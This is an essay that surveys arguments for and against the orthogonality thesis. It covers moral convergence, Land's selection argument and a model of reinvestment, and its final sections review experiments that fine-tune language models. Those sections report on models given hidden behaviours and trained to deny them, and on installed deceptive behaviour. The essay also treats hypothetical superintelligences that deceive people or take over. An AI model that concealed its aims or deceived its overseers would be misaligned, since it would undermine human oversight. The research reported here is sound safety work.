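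Realism and internalism both have substantial support among specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is). Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards externalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. But Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller. Most of those who hold both views presumably accept one of the usual versions of internalism, under which a paperclip maximiser is still possible.

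### The case for moral convergence

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives one of the fullest defences of the objection in the 2023 essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. An AI that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that no bachelor is married. People learn such facts by reasoning rather than observation, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI that can work them out should be able to work out moral facts too. Choosing means well is only one part of reasoning well, so it would be odd for a mind to reason brilliantly about everything except what is worth doing. The essay also argues that evolution built people to reproduce but gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to work out ethics.

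In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) also compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all get the same result. If moral truths are real in the same way, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. *Can AI do philosophy?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the odds at about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly.

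A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay doubted that reasoning leads to moral truth from every starting point. The commenter compared possible beliefs to a huge spider's web with many clusters, each a consistent and defensible set of views. On this view, reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks out the true one, so someone who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. Bentham's Bulldog answered that we can use reasoning to grasp new truths as well as to tidy up the beliefs we already have. Much of the dispute over whether a superintelligence would discover moral facts depends on which of them is right. A comparison with mathematics doesn't settle the dispute, because false beliefs about arithmetic lead to contradictions and collapsed bridges, and it isn't obvious that false beliefs about ethics must lead to either.

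The comparison with mathematics is even weaker evidence that knowing moral facts would motivate an agent. Mathematicians know that there are infinitely many primes, but this knowledge doesn't determine what they want. Sekatskaya says that recognising an obligation is "fundamentally different" from being necessitated to fulfil it, and that free agents can do what they know to be wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that an agent with a powerful urge to make paperclips would realise, on first feeling pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about, just as people have reasoned their way out of some moral views that rested only on disgust. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that an AI that couldn't feel anything might try to become conscious, as we might try an unfamiliar experience if a great many aliens told us it was the best thing there is. But people who try such things already want good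 experiences. A paperclip maximiser would try pleasure only if it expected more paperclips as a result. If it thought the experience might change its goal, it would have a reason to refuse, like Gandhi with the pill.

The essay is more persuasive when it warns against trusting our imaginations. We can picture a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips, but we can also picture one that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false. Nobody would expect a real superintelligence to be a creationist. This is a fair point against anyone who relies only on being able to picture the paperclip maximiser. But a creationist machine would make bad predictions about fossils and viruses, while nobody has identified a prediction that a machine would get wrong because it wanted paperclips.

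Bentham's Bulldog is 85% confident in moral realism and gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50% chance of being true. If those doubts about the thesis came entirely from this argument, the chance that its other three premises are all true, given realism, would have to be about 59%, which is a lot of confidence to place in the claims about motivation in particular.

### More recent defences

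Several recent writers argue that AI systems would converge on moral conclusions, which is easier to support than the claim that the systems would act on those conclusions. Lu argues that if some moral claims are true for everyone, an AI that tested its judgements against reasons, counterexamples and consistency could come to share some of them with humans. But Lu is describing an AI with its own ethics, which requires, among other things, an intention to do what is right, so the argument starts with an agent that already has a moral aim.

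John Matrix, writing on LessWrong, proposes "Instrumental Moral Convergence", the hypothesis that capable reasoning systems reconstruct ethical conclusions by reasoning alone when they have enough information about beings with goals. Matrix reports some preliminary evidence for it. Even good evidence for the hypothesis would leave open whether a system acts on its conclusions, since a fraudster, for example, can benefit from knowing what honesty requires without being honest.

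*A testable approach to AI value alignment* asks what we should think if a superintelligence had arrived in the 1800s, adopted the values of the time and permitted slavery. The post argues that when a goal describes something discoverable, reasoning and evidence can make values converge even if the orthogonality thesis is true. That seems right for some goals. If two agents both want to do whatever is right, and one of them finds out that slavery is wrong, the other can learn it too. But learning that slavery is wrong wouldn't change an agent's goal of making paperclips, because that goal doesn't mention what is right.

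Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, goes further and calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. Part of the argument rests on the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces. On this argument, a machine that had to deal with people would need a rich model of them, including their ethics. But the law limits how simple a controller can be, whatever its goal.

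In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should make sure the AIs they build consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Such an AI is possible, as the orthogonality thesis implies. But if every sufficiently intelligent AI had to respond to moral arguments, developers would have less need to make sure theirs did.

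### Irrational or unintelligent?

Both sides of this dispute use Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational person would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. Bostrom thinks the man may be irrational without being unintelligent.

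The details of the case favour Bostrom. Parfit stipulates that the man has made no factual mistake. He knows that the operation on Tuesday will hurt far more than the one on Wednesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a conventional calendar. More information or more time to think wouldn't reveal an error, so if he is irrational, the fault is in what he wants.

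Parfit uses the case against the view that rationality is only acting consistently on one's own preferences. That view implies that the man is rational, and since he plainly isn't, Parfit concludes that the view is wrong. The argument works only if the man reasons well, because otherwise defenders of the view could call him irrational too. So someone who accepts Parfit's argument has a reason to accept that an intelligent person can want something absurd. Another commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay objected that assuming enough intelligence brings this fuller kind of rationality would be circular, since that is the point in dispute.

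The man's attitude can still harm his planning. If he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday, he might pay $1 on Monday to exchange it for a much more painful one on Tuesday, because he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain in the normal way, so he pays another $1 to go back to the Wednesday operation. He has then spent $2 to end up with the operation he started with. If he is intelligent, he will foresee this and either keep the original booking or find a way to stop himself from changing it back. If his aim were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, his indifference would make him plan very badly. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have these problems, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

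### Does education improve people's goals?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far, so he rejects the thesis in its "practically-relevant version" and believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argues from history that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and has helped to end slavery and emancipate women. In the usual story, the paperclip maximiser masters moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal, which Aaronson thinks is possible but not trivial.

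He calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. The more moral side won, partly because it attracted more of the best minds. The academics who supported the Nazis were mostly mediocre, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

The Second World War is a flawed test because many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jewish or had Jewish families, and they left Europe because the Nazis persecuted them. Their choice of side is therefore weak evidence about whether intelligence makes people good. The longer history of moral progress is better evidence, but a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay offered another explanation for it. Knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral ones, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Someone who cares about suffering, and learns how much enslaved people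 suffer, may turn against slavery without acquiring a new terminal goal. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care about suffering, so it could learn the same facts and treat them only as information about people.

Another commenter looked for a correlation, among people alive today, between scores on the ACT, an American college entrance test, and agreement with various statements about doing good. The commenter used PersonalityMap, a website with an AI model that predicts how answers to different survey questions are related. The model predicted no meaningful positive correlation, but its predictions are about what people say about themselves, so they are very weak evidence either way.

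Aaronson later became less sure of his position. In his 2025 blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. By September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he was alarmed about AI and wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes. This doesn't contradict what he said in 2023, because he never denied the weak form. His doubts were about which minds we are likely to get and how much effort it takes to get a strange one.

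### Knowing what is right without caring

If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, the objection fails at once. Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- The agent may have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs make it want.
- An agent may be able to become as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
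- Engineers may be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, but which still pursues whatever goal they choose.

In response to the suggestion about overriding desires, Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody can write desires directly into an AI. Developers train it and get whatever desires the training produces. That is true, but Bostrom only needs such a desire to be possible, and training could have produced it.

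Dung argues that the objection rests on a misreading of the thesis, which is that intelligence is independent of terminal goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and give perfect answers to questions about what it ought to do. If its only terminal goal is to make paperclips, it still has no motive to act on those answers or to change its goal to fit them.

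People seem to revise their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that our terminal goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. That explanation works only if we leave out most of what people say they live for. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that goals may be independent of intelligence in AI systems but not in humans.

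Dung also discusses an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton that threatens the strong form more directly. Railton cites findings such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, removing an AI's moral responsiveness might seriously damage its general intelligence. Dung again answers that moral understanding needn't bring moral motivation. This works if Railton means only moral reasoning, but responding properly to someone's pain may include being moved by it. In that case, an intelligent agent without moral motives would be impaired in other ways too. Railton's evidence comes from human brains, in which the two capacities developed together, so it shows at most that they depend on each other in humans.

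Dung answers the argument from internalism by pointing to *amoralists*, people who understand moral theory very well and aren't moved by it. A strong internalist can accept that some professors of ethics are like this, but says they aren't making genuine moral judgements. On this view, when such a professor says that lying is wrong, "wrong" means something like "what other people call wrong". Internalism is therefore a claim about when to call something a moral judgement, and doesn't predict how a machine will behave. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is not comforting.

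Yudkowsky tries to block the objection at an earlier point by saying that the paperclip maximiser has no view about what is better or justified at any level. If we instead describe it as having its own version of our values, with "more paperclips" in the place of "better", someone can ask why such an intelligent machine doesn't notice that our values are more justified than its own. We could answer that it also has its own standard of justification, but then the same person can ask why it doesn't notice that ours is the better standard, and so on without end.

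A maximiser would not be evidence against moral realism, contrary to what some people think, because it never considers whether its goal is justified. We could watch it rewrite itself many times without learning whether its goal was as justified as ours.

### Could a mind predict moral talk without understanding it?

One way to strengthen the objection is to consider a paperclip maximiser surrounded by people. They would fight hard against being turned into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict their actions, which depend on what they think is right. If their moral beliefs reflect moral truths, and moral truths motivate anyone who knows them, then the machine can't learn enough to defeat us without coming to care about us.

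Even if moral truths do motivate, there are gaps in the argument that a machine would have to learn them to predict human resistance. A machine powerful enough to ignore resistance wouldn't need to predict it, and neither would one whose plan nobody noticed until it was too late. A machine might also know moral truths only implicitly, as patterns in human behaviour, and that kind of knowledge might not motivate. Most importantly, predicting people requires knowing what they believe is right, which may differ from what is right. Someone predicting the politics of 1800 had to know that many people would defend slavery, but not whether slavery was wrong. An anthropologist can learn a community's taboos well enough to predict how its members will act without feeling bound by those taboos.

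Suppose, then, that the machine can predict everything people will ever say or think about right and wrong. Arbital lists six ways in which a universalist internalist could respond, and each has its price:

- Look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about the maximiser. Someone then has to find it.
- Deny that the machine is intelligent. It will go on building Dyson spheres.
- Deny that it truly understands morality. In that case a mind can lack moral understanding and be none the worse at prediction or planning.
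- Insist that it must be less capable than a mind without its defect. This does contradict the thesis, but it needs an example of something the machine can't do.
- Accept nihilism, on the grounds that a true moral argument would have to persuade everyone and none persuades the machine. According to Arbital this undermines itself, because the machine doesn't accept that demand either.
- Give up universalist internalism, and accept that what is right may leave some minds unmoved.

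Lu's way of judging such cases reaches much the same conclusion as denying that the machine understands. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its success to brute-force search and human-written rules, not insight. The Go program AlphaGo found new moves that professionals went on to study, so it was more natural to say that it understood the game. Lu would similarly credit an AI with an ethics of its own when moral reasoning, intention and reflection best explain what it does. The maximiser would fail this test however well it predicted us, because its behaviour is easier to explain by its desire for paperclips.

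The objection faces a dilemma. If perfect prediction is enough for moral understanding, then understanding doesn't seem to guarantee a motive, because an agent can forecast what people will say without agreeing with them. If understanding takes something more, a superintelligence could plan just as well without it, so we can't assume that it would ever know the moral facts in the way that motivates. A defender of the objection could escape the dilemma by showing that this additional element also makes an agent better at prediction or planning. Railton's hypothesis is an attempt to show this, and good evidence for it in minds unlike ours would be a serious problem for the strong form.

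Even if all four premises were true, a superintelligence might not do what we want. Sekatskaya points out that if it found that the values people had given it were wrong, it would be obliged to disobey them. Its morality might also look very strange to us, since people may be badly mistaken about ethics. Dung and Bentham's Bulldog both conclude that if human extinction were the morally best outcome, we ought not to resist it.

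## Would competition between agents weed out arbitrary goals?

Arbitrary goals could die out even if no agent had a reason to give one up. If agents with certain goals gain resources faster than the rest, they may eventually control almost everything. Nick Land expects something like this, and he thinks the winners will be agents that want intelligence for its own sake.

### Land's will to think

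Land starts from the instrumental goals that almost any capable agent would supposedly share, such as self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity. He calls them Omohundro drives, after Steve Omohundro, who described them. Bostrom treats such drives as means to some further end. Land instead says that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He argues that whenever nature has produced a terminal goal, it has done so by exaggerating an instrumental one.

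Pollack thinks Land may be right that values such as love and loyalty began as adaptations that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But Pollack replies that if that is all they are, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including very human ones. We can't tell from a goal's origin whether an agent will keep it. For example, a taste for sugar began as a way of getting calories, but people now enjoy sweeteners that have none.

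Land also argues that a mind thinks only if something drives it to, so an intelligent mind has to want to think. Such a mind also works on itself, he argues, and will sooner or later examine its own goals. He finds it laughable that it would go on serving a goal imposed from outside. He points out that people did not evolve to care only about spreading their genes, and suggests that large brains took so long to evolve because minds are so hard to enslave. One critic offered a simpler explanation, that the drawbacks of large brains may outweigh the benefits until a species is social enough for its members to learn from each other.

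The argument has a gap, because a paperclip maximiser can value thinking purely as a means to more paperclips. One of Land's more sympathetic readers conceded this, but suggested that the part of a mind that scores outcomes might stay simple while the other parts became more intelligent and learned to work around it. That could happen, but it would threaten a benevolent goal as much as a wish for paperclips, as would the self-spreading processes that worried Christiano.

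Land thinks the story of Gandhi and the murder pill avoids the hard case. He imagines a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land says that refusing this pill means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, which he considers self-defeating. A critic replied that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. Gandhi also doesn't need to foresee the change in detail. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to risk a 10% chance of corrupting its goal faces a similar choice, and it can use its present goal to decide.

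As a last resort, Land appeals to competition. If agents that take the pill defeat those that refuse it, they will control the future, regardless of which side had the better argument.

### An AI that loses its goal

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier post by Anthony Berglas, describes how such a contest might go. Suppose several superintelligent AIs make paperclips, and an error leaves one of them with no goal except to exist. It no longer uses any resources on paperclips, so it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but some small disturbance will eventually knock it over, and it won't right itself.

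Berglas goes further, claiming that existing is the only ultimate goal any agent has. On this view, a paperclip AI makes paperclips only because people would otherwise turn it off, much as an apple tree makes apples because people then look after it. This confuses what an agent wants with why agents of its kind still exist. For example, a retriever fetches because it wants the ball, even if breeders kept its ancestors for their fetching.

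The pencil comparison also leaves out goal preservation. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to check its own code for errors and to stop a neighbour that no longer values paperclips from taking the iron. Whether it would act in time depends partly on how quickly the neighbour catches up with it.

### The 2026 version of the argument

lumpenspace's *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is a more careful development of Land's position. It concedes that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, that strange minds are possible, and that no argument would persuade every mind. It also accepts that a crude AI with access to automated laboratories and money could do enormous damage without reflecting on anything. What lumpenspace denies is that we should expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay committed to some simple goal left over from its training. Among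 agents that compete in rich environments, the post argues, the winners will tend to be those whose goals already favour intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world better.

This is because a narrow goal supposedly costs something to carry. To keep its goal while it takes over the world, a paperclip maximiser has to:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win;
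- keep a usable concept of a paperclip through every change in its ontology;
- go on wanting paperclips after working out that the goal is an accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
- defend itself against rivals that aim directly at general capability.

The first and last items apply to any agent that wants to win. The second is a real disadvantage, but an agent that wants intelligence also needs a concept of intelligence that survives changes in its ontology. On the third, a critic said that people know evolution gave them their values and still care about those values, and that the post gives no reason why an AI would be different. As the fourth suggests, an agent that turns down useful upgrades to protect its goal could fall behind one that accepts them all.

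A narrow goal may also save resources. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, an agent trained for one purpose needn't learn features of its environment that are irrelevant to its reward, while full generality takes too many resources to be practical. But this saving would be small for an agent that had to defeat every rival, since almost anything might be relevant.

lumpenspace offers human beings as weak evidence. An alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't guess that evolution had selected its builders for finding food and mates. The urge to explore the next valley has turned into mapping the cosmic microwave background, so goals seem to broaden as intelligence grows. This is a fair point about people, whose curiosity was never attached to any particular valley. It is awkward for the argument from selection, though. The post's own examples of how far we have come include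 birth control and monasteries, and people who choose either tend to leave fewer descendants. If reflection can lead people away from what selection rewards, we can't assume that it leads AIs towards it.

To its credit, the post lists observations that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general expansion of their options.
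- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to destabilise parochial goals in humans or AIs.
- A single dominant agent locks in a narrow goal before selection can act. lumpenspace says this would make the view much less comforting, even if it were right about the long run.

One reader who broadly agreed with the post still struggled to make its claim concrete enough to bet on. A simple model can at least show what the claim about selection requires.

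### Reinvesting and spending

Suppose every agent's resources yield 10% a year. Each agent reinvests a share *s* of the yield and spends the rest on its terminal goal, so its resources grow by a factor of 1 + 0.1*s* each year. If it starts level with a rival that reinvests everything, the ratio of its resources to the rival's after *t* years is:

((1 + 0.1*s*) / 1.1)^*t*

The table shows how much of their combined resources the first agent would have:

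| Share of yield reinvested | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 47.7% | 28.7% |
| 90% | 45.4% | 28.6% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 28.3% | 0.9% | almost nothing |

An agent that keeps diverting resources to paperclips while it competes will therefore lose out eventually, even if it diverts very little. Land, Berglas and lumpenspace are right about this part of the argument.

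But a paperclip maximiser can reinvest everything now and make its paperclips later. Readers of Land raised this objection years before the 2026 post, pointing out that an agent can put its final goal aside until it has a monopoly on power. Until then, such an agent belongs in the top row of the table.

An agent that wants paperclips will delay making them only if it is patient enough. Suppose its resources grow by 10% a year, so that waiting a year lets it make 1.1 times as many paperclips. If it values each paperclip 5% less for every year of delay, waiting a year is worth 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times as much as making them now, so it waits. If it discounts them by 10% a year, waiting is worth only 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as much, so it makes paperclips immediately and its rivals overtake it. In this model, competition weeds out impatient agents, whatever their goals.

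The outcome of Berglas's example also depends on how patient the AIs are. Suppose there are 1,000 equal AIs and one loses its goal. If the other 999 spend a tenth of their yield on paperclips, the one without a goal needs about 760 years to match their combined resources. If they spend half, it needs about 150. If they reinvest everything, it never gains on them.

A paperclip maximiser that delays making paperclips so it can keep growing faces two problems. Once it starts turning its machines into paperclips, any rival that is still investing could overrun it, so it has to win first or reach a secure agreement. And if growth never ends, it always has a reason to wait another year. It might then never make a paperclip, like the agent that kept putting off pressing a button, and its behaviour would look much like the pursuit of capability that Land predicts. In a universe with finite resources,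 however, growth has to stop at some point.

lumpenspace could answer that even a patient agent has to pay for carrying its goal. If that takes 1% of its yield forever, it belongs in the second row and slowly loses ground. If the cost is a fixed amount, it hardly matters. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 units of resources, which yield 100 units in the first year, and spends one unit every year on looking after its goal. Against a rival with no such cost, its share never falls below 49.7%. The argument therefore needs a cost that grows roughly in proportion to the agent. lumpenspace says that translating "paperclip" into the terms of fundamental physics will matter more as an agent comes to dominate the future, but doesn't show that the cost would grow this fast.

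It also needs a lot of time. Growing at 10% a year for 1,000 years would multiply an agent's resources by about 10⁴¹. A tonne of machines that grew this much would weigh more than the Milky Way. Once growth stopped, each agent's share of resources would stay roughly the same unless agents could take them from each other.

Benevolent agents do worse in the model. A paperclip maximiser can leave its iron as machines for a century without losing anything, but people who need food and medicine can't wait that long. An agent that looks after them has to keep spending resources, like the agents in the lower rows. If competition is as harsh as Land supposes, it could eliminate concern for people well before it eliminated a paperclip goal that can wait.

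### Would the most intelligent agents win?

The model treats all growth alike, whereas Land and lumpenspace expect competition to favour intelligence in particular. But thinking uses resources that an agent could otherwise reinvest. Suppose an agent spends a fifth of its yield on thinking and reinvests the rest. If thinking raises the yield from 10% to 12%, the agent grows by 0.8 × 12% = 9.6% a year, which is slower than a simpler rival that reinvests its whole 10%. If thinking raises the yield to 15%, the agent grows by 12% a year, which is faster than the rival.

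A commenter on the 2026 post gave the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. Simple software agents might do even better, since they could copy themselves using few resources and adopt useful tricks from each other. Huge numbers of these fast-changing agents might defeat a few very intelligent ones. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

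Another critic took the objection further, arguing that intelligence has been useful so far largely because it has opened up new sources of energy. If none are eventually left to find, extra thinking may become wasteful, and the winners could be "locusts", probes just intelligent enough to spread through space and consume whatever they reach. Defenders of Land's view replied that intelligence gains at least as much energy as it uses, as the human share of the Earth's energy suggests, and that good strategy would still matter in a war between probes.

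Nobody knows what the returns to intelligence would be at that stage. Humanity's success is only one case, and it comes from a period when there were still new sources of energy to find. If locust-like agents filled the universe, paperclip maximisers would fare badly, but Land's prediction would also be wrong, because selection would have stopped favouring more intelligence.

### One early winner

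Competition can also end if an agent with a narrow goal gains a decisive advantage and then prevents any rival from arising. lumpenspace calls this the real crux. In the model, an agent that spends a tenth of its yield on paperclips still has 45% of the resources after 20 years. If luck or a technical breakthrough settles the contest by then, its goal will have handicapped it only slightly.

lumpenspace replies that winning doesn't remove the need for intelligence. The winner still has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats that it can't fully model. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world, and that neither escaped the pressure of selection.

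However, empires consist of people who die, disagree and can't inspect each other's minds. An AI could copy its goal exactly and compare the copies for errors. One commenter observed that the largest organised powers on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time, which suggests that lasting control might be easier than lumpenspace thinks. A winner that needs intelligence to stay in power has an instrumental reason to stay intelligent, but its terminal goal could still be to make paperclips.

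A reader who commented on a draft of the post thought an agent could win permanently and keep its goal stable, but only with some goals. Narrow goals that engineers could specify completely might be safe from drift, whereas an aesthetic goal might contain hidden contradictions. If so, the simplicity that lumpenspace regards as a weakness would make a goal easier to lock in.

### Which claim does this threaten?

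Several critics complained that the post attacks a claim nobody makes. One said that both forms of the thesis are about what someone with a deep understanding of minds could design, and that it is trivially false that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. lumpenspace answered that the strong thesis is that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that the post disputes this.

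The critics are right about Yudkowsky's two forms of the thesis. lumpenspace accepts the weak form, and the strong form, as Arbital defines it, would fail only if wanting paperclips were itself a handicap. Agents with other goals can be impatient too, and an agent paid to make paperclips would also have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip. lumpenspace's post suggests one other handicap, the difficulty of staying committed to an accidental goal, but this is the claim it supports least.

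Some people do read the orthogonality thesis too strongly, however. Other participants in the discussion said that when someone suggests an AI might develop complex or interesting goals, people often cite the thesis as if it ruled this out. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes this partly to the name, which invites a stronger reading than the arguments for possibility can support. The argument from selection does have some force against empirical orthogonality, because it gives a reason to expect that few long-term survivors of open competition will be impatient or have goals that keep putting them at a large disadvantage.

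Competition gives little reason to expect the surviving agents to agree on goals. One critic pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, since mathematics extends in more directions than any mind can explore. Another noted that if an agent sees its commitment to some outcome as part of the self it wants to preserve, its drive for self-preservation amounts in practice to having that outcome as a terminal goal.

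## What do today's trained AI systems show about goals and capability?

Most of the agents discussed so far are imaginary, but researchers now change the aims of real AI systems and measure what else changes. A single capable system that pursued an odd goal for its own sake would support the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. Well-behaved systems could not refute the weak form, however many there were, because it claims only that a capable system with an odd goal is possible. Experiments could count against the strong form more directly, by showing that a certain kind of goal always makes systems less capable, however carefully engineers install it.

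The systems in these experiments are large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train them further to be useful assistants. Researchers usually change a model's aims by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little more on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning alters the same network that stores the model's knowledge, so it can damage the model's skills whatever the examples are about.

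A fair test therefore needs a control. Suppose a model scores 80% on a maths test and 74% after fine-tuning towards an odd goal. If a copy fine-tuned in the same way towards an ordinary goal scores 75%, the odd goal accounts for only one of the six lost points.

A lower score may also mean that a model isn't fully using its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from effort by testing models on parts of a task and then on the whole task. A model might take many measurements when its only job is to estimate a quantity, but too few when the estimate is one step in a longer job. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities on the whole task. This is also a reason not to assume that a language model has a terminal goal. The experiments instill tendencies to behave in certain ways, which may or may not amount to wanting something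 for its own sake.

### Training models towards unusual aims

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, self-promotion, opposing AI regulation and having secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers fine-tuned some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it. Every version showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

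Sheshadri and colleagues were testing methods of finding hidden behaviours, so capability was a secondary concern. They did check three of the models on four tests of following instructions, and the models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. The three models also sometimes made up facts, went off topic or produced inappropriate content, which the researchers regard as normal for narrow fine-tuning of a fairly small model.

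The researchers had earlier found a more striking fault. Many of the models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message as well. This happened because about 11% of the examples in one training set mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models with the same hidden behaviours, the rate in the worst case fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Someone who had tested only the first batch could easily have concluded that hidden aims damage a model.

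Much of the work in this area provides no evidence about capability because nobody measured it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. According to their review, Marks and colleagues (2025) reported how often a model with a hidden objective showed the intended behaviour, but not whether it had lost any general ability. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) did check for this when they installed deceptive behaviour, and found that scores on general tests rose or fell by 1% to 6%.

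Wang and colleagues also trained their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They compared training the model to copy biased answers with training it on pairs of answers to learn which one to prefer. Among the models that had clearly acquired the bias, those trained on pairs kept more of their medical accuracy. They scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher on a scale where 1 means no worse than the original model.

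The researchers then tried undoing part of the training by averaging a biased model's weights (the numbers that make up its network) with the original's. When they kept 80% of the change, one model was still as biased as before. As they kept less, its medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97 on the same scale. But when they kept 60% or less, the bias was too weak to meet their standard.

So the same bias can reduce a model's skill a lot or very little, depending on how engineers install it. This fits the strong form, which compares the best agents of each kind rather than the first ones anyone builds. But it is far from proof, because a bias about doses is much smaller than a terminal goal.

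Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, came closer to changing what a model values. They wrote 594 statements expressing Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence, power, security and tradition, and asked three models to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated them. For each value, they trained a copy of each model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its other ratings the same. The table compares each original model with the average of its ten altered copies on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

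| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.1% | 65.9% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 67.1% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 87.2% |

The losses are small, and the change in values may not have caused them. The researchers trained a control on the same survey with the ratings unchanged, which is the right comparison, but their capability figures compare the altered copies with models that had no extra training.

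The training changed the models' survey answers and also how they judged who was in the wrong in personal disputes posted on Reddit. On the researchers' measure, these judgements moved in the expected direction by about 5 points for Falcon, 11 for Llama and 19 for Qwen. Conformity was an exception. The models learned to rate it low in the survey, but their judgements of the disputes did not move as expected.

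Some aims seem harder to train into a model than others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to serve a different party: the user, OpenAI's leadership, or the grader that scores the model's work. When asked about its preferences, the version trained to serve users still named the grader as the party it served on 5% of questions and the leadership on 7%. The other two versions named a wrong party on at most 2%. Earlier attempts at the user version sometimes produced reasoning that system instructions outrank a user's, an idea the new training data didn't contain.

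The model had presumably learned that idea in its earlier training. If so, the obstacle came from this model's history, and its intelligence may have played no part. For a model with a different history, serving users might have been easier than serving graders.

A critic of the thesis points to agents that learn to play Minecraft through rewards. An agent generally fails if engineers reward it only for winning, but does much better if they reward it for exploring and collecting resources, even though those aren't what they ultimately want. The critic concludes that for almost any way of building agents, some goals will produce more capable agents than others. The simulated birds that ate more worms when they also liked novelty support this. But the critic accepts that some other design might work equally well for every goal, which is closer to what the strong form claims.

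### Narrow training with broad effects

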